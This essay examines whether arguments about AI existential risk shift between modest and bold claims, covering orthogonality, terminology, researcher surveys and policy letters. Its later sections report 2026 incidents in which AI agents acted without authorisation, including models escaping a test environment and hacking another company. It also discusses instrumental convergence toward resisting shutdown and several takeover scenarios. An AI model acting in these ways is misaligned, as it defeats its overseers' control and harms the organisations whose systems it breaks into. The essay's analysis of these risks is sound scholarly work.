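RobertM wrote his comment in 2023 while arguing with Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who had made the motte-and-bailey charge against the orthogonality thesis. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose opposed a moratorium on AI research and remarked that the core argument of *Superintelligence* had aged poorly. She added in a comment that the orthogonality thesis was "basically a motte-and-bailey". She wrote that people argue for the very weak claim that any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, then pretend to have shown something like a lack of correlation between the two in the systems we actually build.

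RobertM denied it and argued for the bolder claim instead of retreating. He wrote that human-friendly goals are "an extremely tiny section of an enormously broad space", so we need a specific reason to expect training to produce them. The only supporting evidence he saw was that evolution has produced some tolerable animals, including us. He set this aside because evolution worked under pressures that we know won't apply to AI. He also anticipated the reply that developers can shape an AI's goals through training, and answered that they don't know what goals would emerge in a superintelligent system and have no way to steer them.

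Belrose told people to stop calling the space of minds enormous, and asked how anyone had established "a measure on mind-space that isn't totally arbitrary". A measure here is a rule for how much of the space each region takes up. Without one, calling a region "tiny" has no clear meaning. Having one also wouldn't show that a real training process is equally likely to end up anywhere in the space. She suggested that AI systems trained on similar data might converge on similar concepts and values, much as unrelated animals sometimes evolve similar bodies.

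Passwords illustrate her objection. People don't choose them at random, so "password" is one of the first guesses a thief tries, even though almost all of the roughly 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters are gibberish. Someone who reasoned only from the number of possible strings would conclude that a stranger's eight-letter password is almost certain to be gibberish, and would think "password" no more likely than "xqzvkrjw".

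RobertM could accept all this and still say that, at least for final goals, AI training is more like a random generator than a person choosing a password. His claim that developers can't steer a superintelligence's goals is meant to support that view. Belrose thinks developers have powerful ways to steer AI, because they can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a child's brain. The standard training method uses this access to work out which small change to each connection would most improve the system's behaviour. She thinks this method would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because such a plan is extra machinery that does nothing to win human approval during training.

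RobertM and Belrose disagree about how training works, which directly affects the second factor. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support either side. Disaster may well be likely if RobertM is right, and it probably isn't if Belrose is. RobertM's comment counts in his favour on the motte-and-bailey charge, because he met a challenge to the bolder claim with an argument for it, which Belrose could then attack.

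### Did Bostrom infer "likely" from "possible"?

Belrose later discussed the thesis on video with Lance Bush, a social psychologist and philosopher, and posted the recording on LessWrong. In the comments, she accused Bostrom of the motte and bailey and said that he commits a "possibility-therefore-probability fallacy" in chapters 7 and 8 of *Superintelligence*, on a plain reading of the book. She found this especially damning because the book had changed many people's careers, including her own. She also argued that the thesis is so weak that Bostrom would have had little need to mention it unless he was committing the fallacy.

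A commenter defended Bostrom by quoting a passage from the book. In it, Bostrom warns that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence and scientific curiosity. He then says that an AI that values only calculating the digits of pi is just as possible as one that values human welfare, and "technically a lot easier" to build. From this he concludes that the first superintelligence may have a "random or reductionistic final goal" unless its designers work to prevent it.

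The commenter read Bostrom as using the orthogonality thesis only in the first step, to rebut a careless assumption. A separate premise, that simple goals are easier to build, bears on probability, because a developer who isn't careful might be more likely to end up with whatever goal is easiest to produce.

The commenter is right about this passage. Bostrom uses "may" in his conclusion, which applies only if nobody makes a special effort and depends on a premise about difficulty as well as one about possibility. The premise about difficulty could be false, and the commenter rejected it too. But Belrose accused Bostrom of going straight from possibility to probability, which is a different fault from relying on a false premise. He may have made that leap elsewhere in the two chapters, but Belrose needed to quote an example to support her accusation, and she didn't give one in that exchange.

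Her argument that Bostrom wouldn't otherwise have needed the thesis is weak, because writers often spend time on an obvious point that some of their readers deny. The commenter did concede that Bostrom should have warned about the fallacy by name, and that he deserves part of the blame if readers misunderstood him. The commenter also agreed that people quote the thesis as though it made misalignment likely, which "creates a Motte and Bailey in practice", but couldn't remember Bostrom or Yudkowsky doing this without further argument.

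Others disputed whether the thesis is true. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's stronger form was obviously false, because some goals will be much harder to instil than others if developers lack the right training data. Belrose said that the thesis is trivial only if you adopt unhelpful definitions of "intelligence" and "goal". The commenter who had defended Bostrom agreed that some goals are harder to train into an AI, but thought this was compatible with the thesis. If so, the probability of disaster also depends on how hard it is to train particular goals into an AI, which the thesis does not cover.

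### What the thesis is for

The best reply to Cooper came from a commenter under the original post, who said the thesis is useful against the naive intuition that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be benevolent by default. The thesis is only one component of the case for serious risk, and the other components have to establish how large the risk is.

One of these is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any final goal has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve the goal. Another is that human values are complicated, so a system that skillfully pursues a slightly wrong version of them might produce something terrible. A third is that companies and countries are racing each other, and AI capabilities may advance faster than AI safety. The commenter thought that safety measures would have to be flawless and work on the first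 attempt.

This defence is right about the logic, because an argument can include a weak premise if it has other premises. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the thesis and thinks that, if it is true, there is an 80% chance that somebody builds superintelligence. If somebody does, they think there is a 50% chance that its goals conflict badly with ours, and in that case a 50% chance that nobody can stop it. The product is 19%. Being certain of the thesis would raise it only to 20%, whereas raising either of the 50% figures to 90% would raise it to about 34%. Anyone who wants to show that disaster is likely should therefore spend most of their time on the later premises.

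Whether the defence excuses a speaker depends on what the listener doubted. Bostrom's argument answers a listener who thought that intelligent machines must be kind, but not Cooper, who already accepted that AI could be unfriendly and doubted that the risk was high. The people who quoted Bostrom to Cooper may have been used to arguing with the first kind of sceptic and not noticed that Cooper's doubt was different.

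There is some testimony that this was once a common failing. In a separate exchange on the EA Forum, a critic of the older arguments for AI risk said that many presentations had treated the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence as sufficient to establish a high level of risk. He didn't think either idea was incorrect, but he thought they were not nearly sufficient for that conclusion. The person he was debating accepted that people had mistaken a vague first picture for the whole argument, but compared this to the early days of a scientific field, when researchers have a rough idea and fill in the details later.

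That comparison is generous but reasonable, and it applies to the arguments better than to the people who believed them. If researchers have since found good evidence for the missing premises, the case for likely disaster may be sound now even if it wasn't then. Someone convinced by the first picture in 2014 should still look at the newer evidence before repeating the conclusion. If a field's early members became confident too soon, they may also have later filled in whichever details supported what they already believed.

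Cooper worried mainly about priorities, and that worry applies whichever side is right about training. Even a small chance of hostile AI is a good reason for some people to work on preventing it. But how many people should do so, and which other problems they should leave to do it, depend on whether the chance is closer to 4% or 60%.

### The incidents of 2026

The arguments between Cooper, Belrose and their critics relied almost entirely on theory and on evidence from fairly tame systems. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software, acted without authorisation on real computer systems, including some that belonged to other organisations.

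These incidents leave little doubt about the less dramatic part of the modest claim, that advanced AI can cause harm its developers did not intend. They also show that such systems do not always do as they are told. They provide less direct support for the part about extinction, since none of them came close to causing it.

Unlike the orthogonality thesis, the incidents are also evidence about the second factor. Disaster is likely only if developers fail to keep control of very capable systems, and in these incidents developers tried and failed to confine much less capable ones. An agent that breaks into a system to finish its assigned task also behaves roughly as instrumental convergence predicts, even if it has no wish to hurt anybody.

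How far the incidents of 2026 should move a listener depends on how surprising they would be if disaster weren't coming. Belrose argued in 2023 that nobody gets a complex system exactly right at the first attempt, and that researchers make AI safe by noticing bad behaviour, correcting it and trying again. Someone who agrees should expect some failures while AI is still weak enough for people to correct it. Suppose a listener thinks that incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening if disaster is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. Her odds of disaster should rise by half, which takes a probability of 5% to about 7%, or one of 50% to 60%. With these numbers, the incidents are a reason for more worry, but not enough to convince a sceptic that disaster is likely.

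What happens after each failure is more informative. If Belrose is right, corrections will mostly work and failures of a given kind will become rarer. At least one company reported another breach of its controls after strengthening them. That counts against her view, though any process of trial and error could produce a single repeat. But companies also discovered what their agents had done and interrupted some of their own training in response, which is roughly what her argument requires. A series of incidents that each took longer to discover, or that developers discovered but could not stop, would be much stronger evidence that disaster is likely.

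## Words that can state either a modest or a strong claim

Cooper blamed some of the confusion over the orthogonality thesis on the word "orthogonal". Other common terms in the debate are just as ambiguous. An attentive listener notices when a speaker goes from saying "AI could kill everyone" to "AI will kill everyone", but may not notice when the speaker keeps saying "existential risk" and changes what he means by it. Shackel regards this sort of equivocation as only one way to set up a motte and bailey, and a word can have two senses without anybody using it to dodge a challenge.

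### "Existential risk"

An existential catastrophe, under Bostrom's standard definition, need not kill anyone. For example, machines might keep people alive and comfortable in a world where people never again decide anything important. Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so an existential catastrophe is at least as likely as extinction and could be far more likely.

Some academics use "existential risk" more narrowly. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use it for human extinction, and use "catastrophic risk" for a larger set of disasters that people might survive.

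*Levels of Doom* separates three outcomes: extinction, disempowerment and "eutopia", in which people have the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings. Readers understand disempowerment differently. Some assume it ends in extinction, while others don't count it as doom because they already feel powerless and are reasonably content. In the post's version of the charge, extinction is the bailey and existential risk, meaning "disempowerment or worse", is the motte. The post recommends keeping extinction separate.

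The same post gives an innocent reason to use the wider category. Yudkowsky predicts extinction, but many of his arguments would still apply if the AIs cared about us just enough to keep some of us alive. If an objector says that a superintelligence would probably preserve a few humans, as we preserve pandas, an advocate can fairly reply that this would also be a disaster. The reply is a retreat only if the advocate then goes back to saying that everyone will die, without having answered the objection.

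*Levels of Doom* doesn't name anybody who does this. Even "extinction" leaves room for argument. One reader recalled an old poll that asked whether it would be doom if humanity ended because no more babies were born, but everyone now alive had a happy life and died of old age.

The figures that advocates quote most often come from surveys that combine human extinction and loss of human power. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and uses answers collected in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main results. Researchers put the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human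 power at a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied.

AI Impacts used three versions of the question in that edition. Across all three, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The overall mean is close to the mean for the general version, so the other two can't have changed the average much unless one raised it and the other lowered it. Wording made a much bigger difference elsewhere in the same survey. Researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098.

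The earlier editions show how the wording developed. In 2016, researchers divided their probability among five long-run outcomes of very capable AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst, "extremely bad", which gave extinction only as an example. A respondent who feared a permanent worldwide dictatorship could reasonably have counted that as "extremely bad" too.

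By 2023 there were four questions, one about the overall value of the future and three more directly about extinction. The general extinction question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such outcomes, depending on the question. A journalist could therefore have truthfully written that most respondents gave a chance that high or that most didn't.

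None of these wordings shows how likely researchers think extinction alone is. Suppose Ana gives extinction a 9% chance and permanent disempowerment without extinction a 1% chance, while Ben gives extinction 1% and disempowerment 9%. Both would answer "10%", although Ana thinks extinction is nine times as likely as Ben does.

People who repeat the answers often shorten them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 AI models, uses "existential risk" in its title for the combined outcome of extinction or disempowerment. That is correct by the standard definition, but a reader who thinks the term means extinction will mistake the 10% for the probability of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on the 2023 edition, mentions both outcomes but puts disempowerment in brackets.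 Portfolio warns that the figures are not probabilities of extinction.

Some of the most alarming recent statements are clear about which outcome they mean. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans", according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and thinks this is the most likely outcome. Both men specify extinction, so neither can defend his claim by saying he meant a wider category of outcomes. The philosopher Leonard Dung openly argues for a wider claim, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as an example.

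A headline can still merge existential catastrophe with extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Irreversible loss of control would be an existential catastrophe and might well lead to extinction, but Christiano doesn't say in the quoted words that it would. The wording changed between the speaker and the headline, so the difference isn't evidence that Christiano switches senses. "Existential risk" is ambiguous, but none of these examples shows anyone using the ambiguity to escape an objection.

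### "Intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accuse the standard argument for existential risk from AI of equivocating on "intelligence". They reconstruct the argument, largely from Bostrom's work, as two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).

One argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Some critics think both of its premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them.

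The first premise requires general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. A machine that can only play chess won't escape human control, however well it plays. The second premise requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A chess program can get better at winning without ever evaluating whether winning is worthwhile.

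An argument can have true premises and still be invalid if a word changes meaning between them. For example, plants need sunlight and a steelworks is a plant, but a steelworks doesn't need sunlight.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. They think that if both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so someone brought up to count grains of sand might eventually decide to do something else. An intellect far greater than ours should be able to do the same.

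If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful instead. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, a more powerful version would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think so widely would never think that "keeping a promise is better than not keeping it". They say the line between the thoughts it can and can't have "seems to be arbitrary".

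They also consider two assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. The other is that a machine could recognise the right thing to do and have no motivation to do it. They think each would need a substantial defence. They limit their conclusion, accepting that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument, and that AI with great instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage.

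Cannon posted the paper on LessWrong and asked for criticism. One of the first commenters replied that hardly anyone believes superintelligent AI would definitely be out of human control. The commenter said that nearly all advocates think it *could* be, and that a more pessimistic group, including the commenter, thinks the probability is unacceptably high. One of the paper's authors agreed that certainty might not be required, in which case the argument "has a different shape". Müller and Cannon's premise was stronger than the claim many of their opponents would make.

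The main reply was that an AI can consider a thought without being motivated by it. The same commenter asked readers to imagine that everyone else on Earth is in a secret prison and you are in a simulation with a Go board. If white wins, everybody goes free, and if black wins, they are tortured forever. The people around you in the simulation are not conscious. The commenter argued that you would happily bribe the "person" playing black to lose, and would think it absurd to worry whether this was honourable. You would be as intelligent as you were yesterday and understand honour perfectly well, but you would care much more about the result.

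A commenter who believes in objective moral truths reached the same conclusion another way, arguing that the orthogonality thesis is about combinations of intelligence and goals, not combinations of intelligence and moral beliefs. A machine that wants paperclips could therefore know that making them is wrong and still make them. Another commenter gave the example of the mathematician Andrew Wiles and Hitler, who were both generally intelligent but spent years pursuing very different goals.

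Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains why a machine might reflect on its goal and keep it. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI promises it a huge number of paperclips if it changes its goal and threatens to destroy it if it doesn't. He concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, though he leaves some questions about objective morality unsettled.

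These replies answer the charge of invalidity quite well. An AI may need broad intelligence to be dangerous, and that breadth may well include the ability to think about ethics, but thinking about a better goal is different from adopting it. The replies don't establish that a real AI would probably keep a terrible goal. Several commenters pointed out that real systems might not have stable goals at all. One author suggested that if an AI does reflect on its goals, the results won't be random. A commenter answered that this is little comfort, because intelligent machines could all come to see humans as evil beings who had enslaved them.

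The discussion also contains a small example of the slide from a bold claim to a modest one. When a critic complained that the standard argument covers only one kind of AI, someone replied that this was "not an argument that AI isn't dangerous". The critic answered that it is much easier to show that AI is "dangerous" than that it is "existentially dangerous", which was the topic. One of the authors made a similar point elsewhere in the thread, adding that most technologies can be dangerous. The reply about danger was a single remark, though, and its writer may just have lost track of the question.

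Müller and Cannon take one premise from discussions of superintelligence and another from discussions of goals, and argue that the two don't fit together. This differs from a motte-and-bailey charge because they don't show Bostrom or anyone else defending one sense of "intelligence" under pressure and then returning to the other. If they are right, the standard argument fails to support even the modest claim that AI poses an existential risk, no matter how consistently people use it.

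### "Superintelligence"

During a LessWrong discussion of the Munk Debate, a commenter alleged "a game of motte-and-bailey" over the word "superintelligence". He said people define it as something at least as good as a team of the best humans, and faster, but in practice use it for something that can solve every physical problem in negligible time. He didn't quote anyone doing this. The person he was talking to replied that his own disagreements with LessWrong about the risk mostly didn't depend on how capable superintelligence would be.

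"Superhuman" and "superintelligence" are both used for very different levels of ability. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses "superhuman" for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight". Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which sets no upper limit but doesn't require unlimited power. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence would have almost godlike power.

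These are different people, so the contrast between them doesn't show that anyone switches. Coxon and Kokotajlo also state the bold version openly. They may be predicting what such systems could do rather than defining a word, and a prediction needs a supporting argument.

The gap between the two senses can be large. A research project might take a human team ten years, with six years of thinking and four years of waiting for cells to grow and equipment to arrive. An AI team that is just as clever but thinks a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in about three weeks. It would still wait four years for the rest, so the whole project would go only about two and a half times as fast. A cleverer team might find a way to skip most of the experiments, but that adds a claim of greater intelligence to the claim of greater speed.

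The same gap appears in arguments about how AI might kill everyone. Soares suggested to Scripps News that a self-improving AI might make its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objected that biological work depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of many steps right, and is more likely than not to fail. Someone who has defined superintelligence as a very fast team of experts would have to explain how the team gets round the failed experiments, and can't answer Xing just by saying that a superintelligence would obviously find a way.

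But a dangerous AI may not need godlike abilities. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, told Scripps News that a much smarter and more strategic AI might trick a human into making a deadly virus and releasing it. This assumes great skill at persuasion and biology, but not the power to solve any problem instantly. An advocate who relies on an argument like Larsen's can use the modest definition throughout, in which case the motte-and-bailey charge doesn't apply. The word is ambiguous, but to support the charge, the commenter who made it would have needed to quote someone relying on the strong sense after defending only the modest one.

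### "Fast takeoff"

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human abilities to vastly greater ones. People disagree about how long it will take and about what counts as fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one. The economy now doubles about every 25 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would raise annual growth from a little under 3% to about 19%, which most economists would call an astonishing boom.

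People also use "slow" and "fast" takeoff in other senses. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant acknowledged that some people say "slow takeoff" to mean that no dramatic acceleration will ever happen. Elsewhere, a reader who took "fast" to describe the steepness of the curve suggested replacing the term with a description such as "slow doubling before faster doubling".

One LessWrong post made a motte-and-bailey charge about fast takeoff as a meme. Its author had started an essay but decided the picture was more concise without losing much detail. One commenter appreciated the brevity but worried about rewarding snark, and another asked, "Can you give an example of somebody making that move?"

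Someone answered that it seemed to them to have happened on MIRI's side of a series of debates in 2021, and quotations from those debates followed. In one, Soares, trying to rephrase Yudkowsky's view, says Yudkowsky seems pretty confident that humanity won't pass slowly through a stage of half-capable AI, between systems that memorise shallow patterns and systems that are dangerous. In another, Yudkowsky says his models "permit" a world in which "weird half-able AGIs" affect the Earth for an extended period, but don't require it.

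These quotations don't contradict each other. Someone who gives a sudden jump an 85% chance can be fairly confident of it while still allowing a 15% chance of a long, messy stage. The first quotation is also Soares's attempt at a summary, so any difference might be his mistake. A commenter suggested similarly that Yudkowsky's side expects a very fast takeoff but, if that doesn't happen, expects regulation to hold back AI's economic effects until the systems take over.

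A critic would have a better case with a passage in which Yudkowsky relied on the sudden jump, answered an objection by saying only that a jump was possible, and then relied on it again. Of the four disputes, this one still comes closest to a documented charge, because somebody asked for an example and got names and quotations.

The conditional version makes the view harder to test. In the quoted passages, Yudkowsky also expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, partly because it is easier to sell AI companions than to get permission to use AI to build houses. Someone who thinks AI will never transform anything also expects GDP to stay on trend, so we can't use ordinary growth figures to distinguish the two views. Christiano's slow takeoff, by contrast, would show up in those figures years before the fastest growth began.

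## From a shared warning to drastic policy

People who agree that AI is dangerous may still want very different things done about it. A commenter on the EA Forum invented a conversation in which an advocate misses this. Alice, who researches AI safety, tells Bob that human-level AI will quite possibly arrive within a century and will have a huge impact. Bob agrees, and starts to worry that it will discriminate against people of colour or make wars far more devastating. Alice says she is glad, and at her suggestion Bob starts working on learning from human feedback, a way of training AI on people's judgements of what it does.

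The commenter thought Alice had tricked Bob into this work without convincing him of it, and that given what persuaded him, he should be campaigning against military AI. The commenter compared this to a motte and bailey, with "AI will be a huge deal" as the motte and the particular line of research as the bailey. The commenter then suggested that, more accurately, Alice had explained why Bob should care about one problem and what he could do about another, without noticing that the problems were different. The other participant agreed that people should work on whatever problem convinced them, but saw nothing wrong with starting from a general argument, as long as someone then thinks carefully about what will go wrong.

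A public statement with thousands of signatures raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because the signatories may have thousands of different reasons.

### Four public texts

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute warned that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

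The letter makes the modest claim and a policy claim, but it never calls disaster likely. It connects the two claims with the principle that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Under this principle, a serious possibility of disaster is enough to support a pause. Because the letter states the principle explicitly, anyone who rejects it knows exactly which premise to dispute.

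Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months, and said it hoped the pause would help build political will for it. It also said that its staff had written the letter after consulting experts, and that the other signatories first saw the letter when asked to sign. Not all of them agreed with everything in it.

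The second text is a one-sentence statement from May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, got Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies to sign it. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble, which says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement is meant to open up discussion.

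The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) has a bolder headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". A reader could take this to mean the two risks are about equally large, which the signatories didn't say. They listed AI as a priority alongside nuclear war, and a risk can be a priority because governments have neglected it, even if it is much less likely than the others.

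The third text, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, goes much further. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction", but gives no probability for any of them. It describes the signatories as people who "oppose a rush to superintelligence", but plenty of people oppose a rush without wanting a prohibition.

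The most recent text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was signed by 1,171 employees of the AI companies, according to the letter's own site. They see a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI can do AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research deliberately. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories were asking the government to prepare, and that signing did not amount to asking for a slowdown now. Gold (2026) missed this distinction, reporting in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development.

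The four texts describe the danger in much the same way. AI "can pose" profound risks, extinction is a "risk" or "potential", and loss of control is a "real risk". These are all versions of the modest claim, but the requests range from no specific measure to an open-ended prohibition. A reader who accepts the warning still needs another reason to prefer one request over the others.

People also confuse the texts with one another. In the earlier post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi complained that critics have used the 2023 pause letter for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, as if they must all have wanted a pause. He had signed the sentence about extinction but not the pause letter. These critics attribute the policy claim to people who may have made only the modest claim.

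### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, the policy writer whose tweet called the 2025 statement a prelude to a global monopoly, accepts much of the modest claim. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and considers the use of AI in bioweapons research a real threat. Ball objects to the prohibition, and he explained why in a debate with Tegmark that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

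Ball begins with a legal problem, which is that legislators have to define superintelligence to prohibit it. He expects that by about 2030 an AI system will have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and surpassed everyone at coding and legal reasoning, without threatening to take over the world. He worries that a definition meant to cover dangerous systems would also cover this one.

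Ball then considers how the prohibition would end. Scientists can't agree that superintelligence is safe until somebody has studied it, and Ball thinks nobody can study it properly without building large parts of it in a constrained setting. If the law forbids everyone to build it, governments must authorise some group to do the research, and that group then has a monopoly, perhaps a global one. Ball's own fear is tyranny, in which a few people control the tools of violence and a large underclass has very little power. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, make tyranny more likely.

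This argument explains a remark by Ball that surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement. According to thezvi, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence, because his concern was the condition about proving it safe. Kokotajlo had imagined that the condition was added to win over people like Ball. By Ball's argument, the condition is the dangerous part because a permanent ban needs no authorised researchers. But thezvi doubts that Ball would have kept quiet. A permanent ban would also still need a definition of what is banned and somebody to enforce it.

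The step from authorised research to a monopoly is the weakest. Governments could license several competing laboratories, as they already allow many separate institutions to work with dangerous germs. One critic whom thezvi quotes similarly argued that countries ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Scott Alexander, the author of Slate Star Codex, also asked Ball why even the version of the policy he feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball's answer depends on his belief that a disaster is very unlikely without the policy.

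### Is the vagueness a fault?

Tegmark told Ball that the statement's vagueness "was not a bug, but a feature". He compared it to early opposition to child pornography. People could agree that it should be illegal before anyone had settled whether a child meant someone under 16 or under 18, and their agreement created the political will for experts to work out the details. He had made the same comparison with child labour on social media, where Ball replied that child labour restrictions are far easier to implement.

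Ball has the stronger argument here. A law protecting everyone under 16 and one protecting everyone under 18 are recognisably versions of the same policy. But depending on how superintelligence is defined, a prohibition could ban a product that companies plan to release next year or only a machine that nobody may ever build. People who agree on the word "prohibition" may therefore disagree about almost everything it would do.

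Still, it is reasonable to ask for a goal before settling on how to reach it. Suppose 400 residents sign a petition asking the council to do something about speeding. They have done nothing wrong by not specifying speed bumps. If the council then builds a wall across the road and announces that 400 residents asked for it, the council is at fault. Likewise, anyone who cited the signatures on the 2025 statement as support for a global monopoly would be misleading people.

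In the debate, Tegmark proposed a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, and predicted that China would restrain its own companies because its leaders like to be in control. Other researchers have since drafted an international agreement to carry out the prohibition, but the signatories did not endorse that draft by signing.

The complaint about a false appearance of consensus has more merit. Tegmark said that in a new poll 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. Thezvi reports that the institute's polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. If Tegmark meant the same poll, his 95% is probably everyone except the 5%, including about 31% who supported neither. His figure may accurately measure opposition to a race, but only 64% backed the prohibition.

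The signatories also had different reasons for signing, as Tegmark readily told Ball. Mike Mullen, a former head of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was worried about losing control of AI. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. People can honestly support the same policy for different reasons, but these signatures are poor evidence that disaster is likely, since some signatories may not believe it is. Ball said he wouldn't worry about the result if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether a new model was likely to take over the world. But a panel that could also consider job losses, he said, might block a harmless and useful model. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

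### Did Tegmark retreat?

When Shapira asked how a law could define superintelligence, Tegmark said it wouldn't have to. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, help terrorists make bioweapons or overthrow the government. Ball took this as a change of position, saying that "instead of saying we should ban superintelligence", Tegmark was now proposing some kind of licensing. In closing, Ball remarked that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself.

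A motte and bailey requires a retreat under challenge. Tegmark compared superintelligence to drugs, cars and aeroplanes in his opening statement, before Ball had spoken, which counts against Ball's charge. Tegmark's safety standards could also amount to a prohibition, since no company would get permission if none could show that it would keep a superintelligence under control.

Tegmark softened the policy in one respect. The 2025 statement would prohibit *developing* superintelligence, whereas several of his examples concern what a company must prove before it *launches* a product. He said he would be very happy to start with "one very light requirement", that before launching a system, its makers present a quantitative case that it won't overthrow the US government. But he also said nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence until people can control it.

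The difference between building and launching matters to both men's arguments. A check at launch would avoid the monopoly Ball describes, because many companies could continue their research, but it would do nothing about a system that escapes during testing. In July 2026, as Gold reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Tegmark could defend a launch requirement as a first step towards the prohibition, but if he recommends it because it is light, he can't also expect it to prevent everything the prohibition would.

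### Ball signs a letter

Ball joined OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to lead a team on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan to do so. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he was warning of AI agents that earn their own money and operate beyond human control.

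The 2026 letter is also vague, and Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". A suspicious reader could treat it as a prelude, as Ball treated the 2025 statement, because once governments have the tools to pace AI development everywhere, somebody will want to use them. But Ball's two positions are consistent, because the employees asked for a plan that governments might never use, while the 2025 signatories asked for a prohibition.

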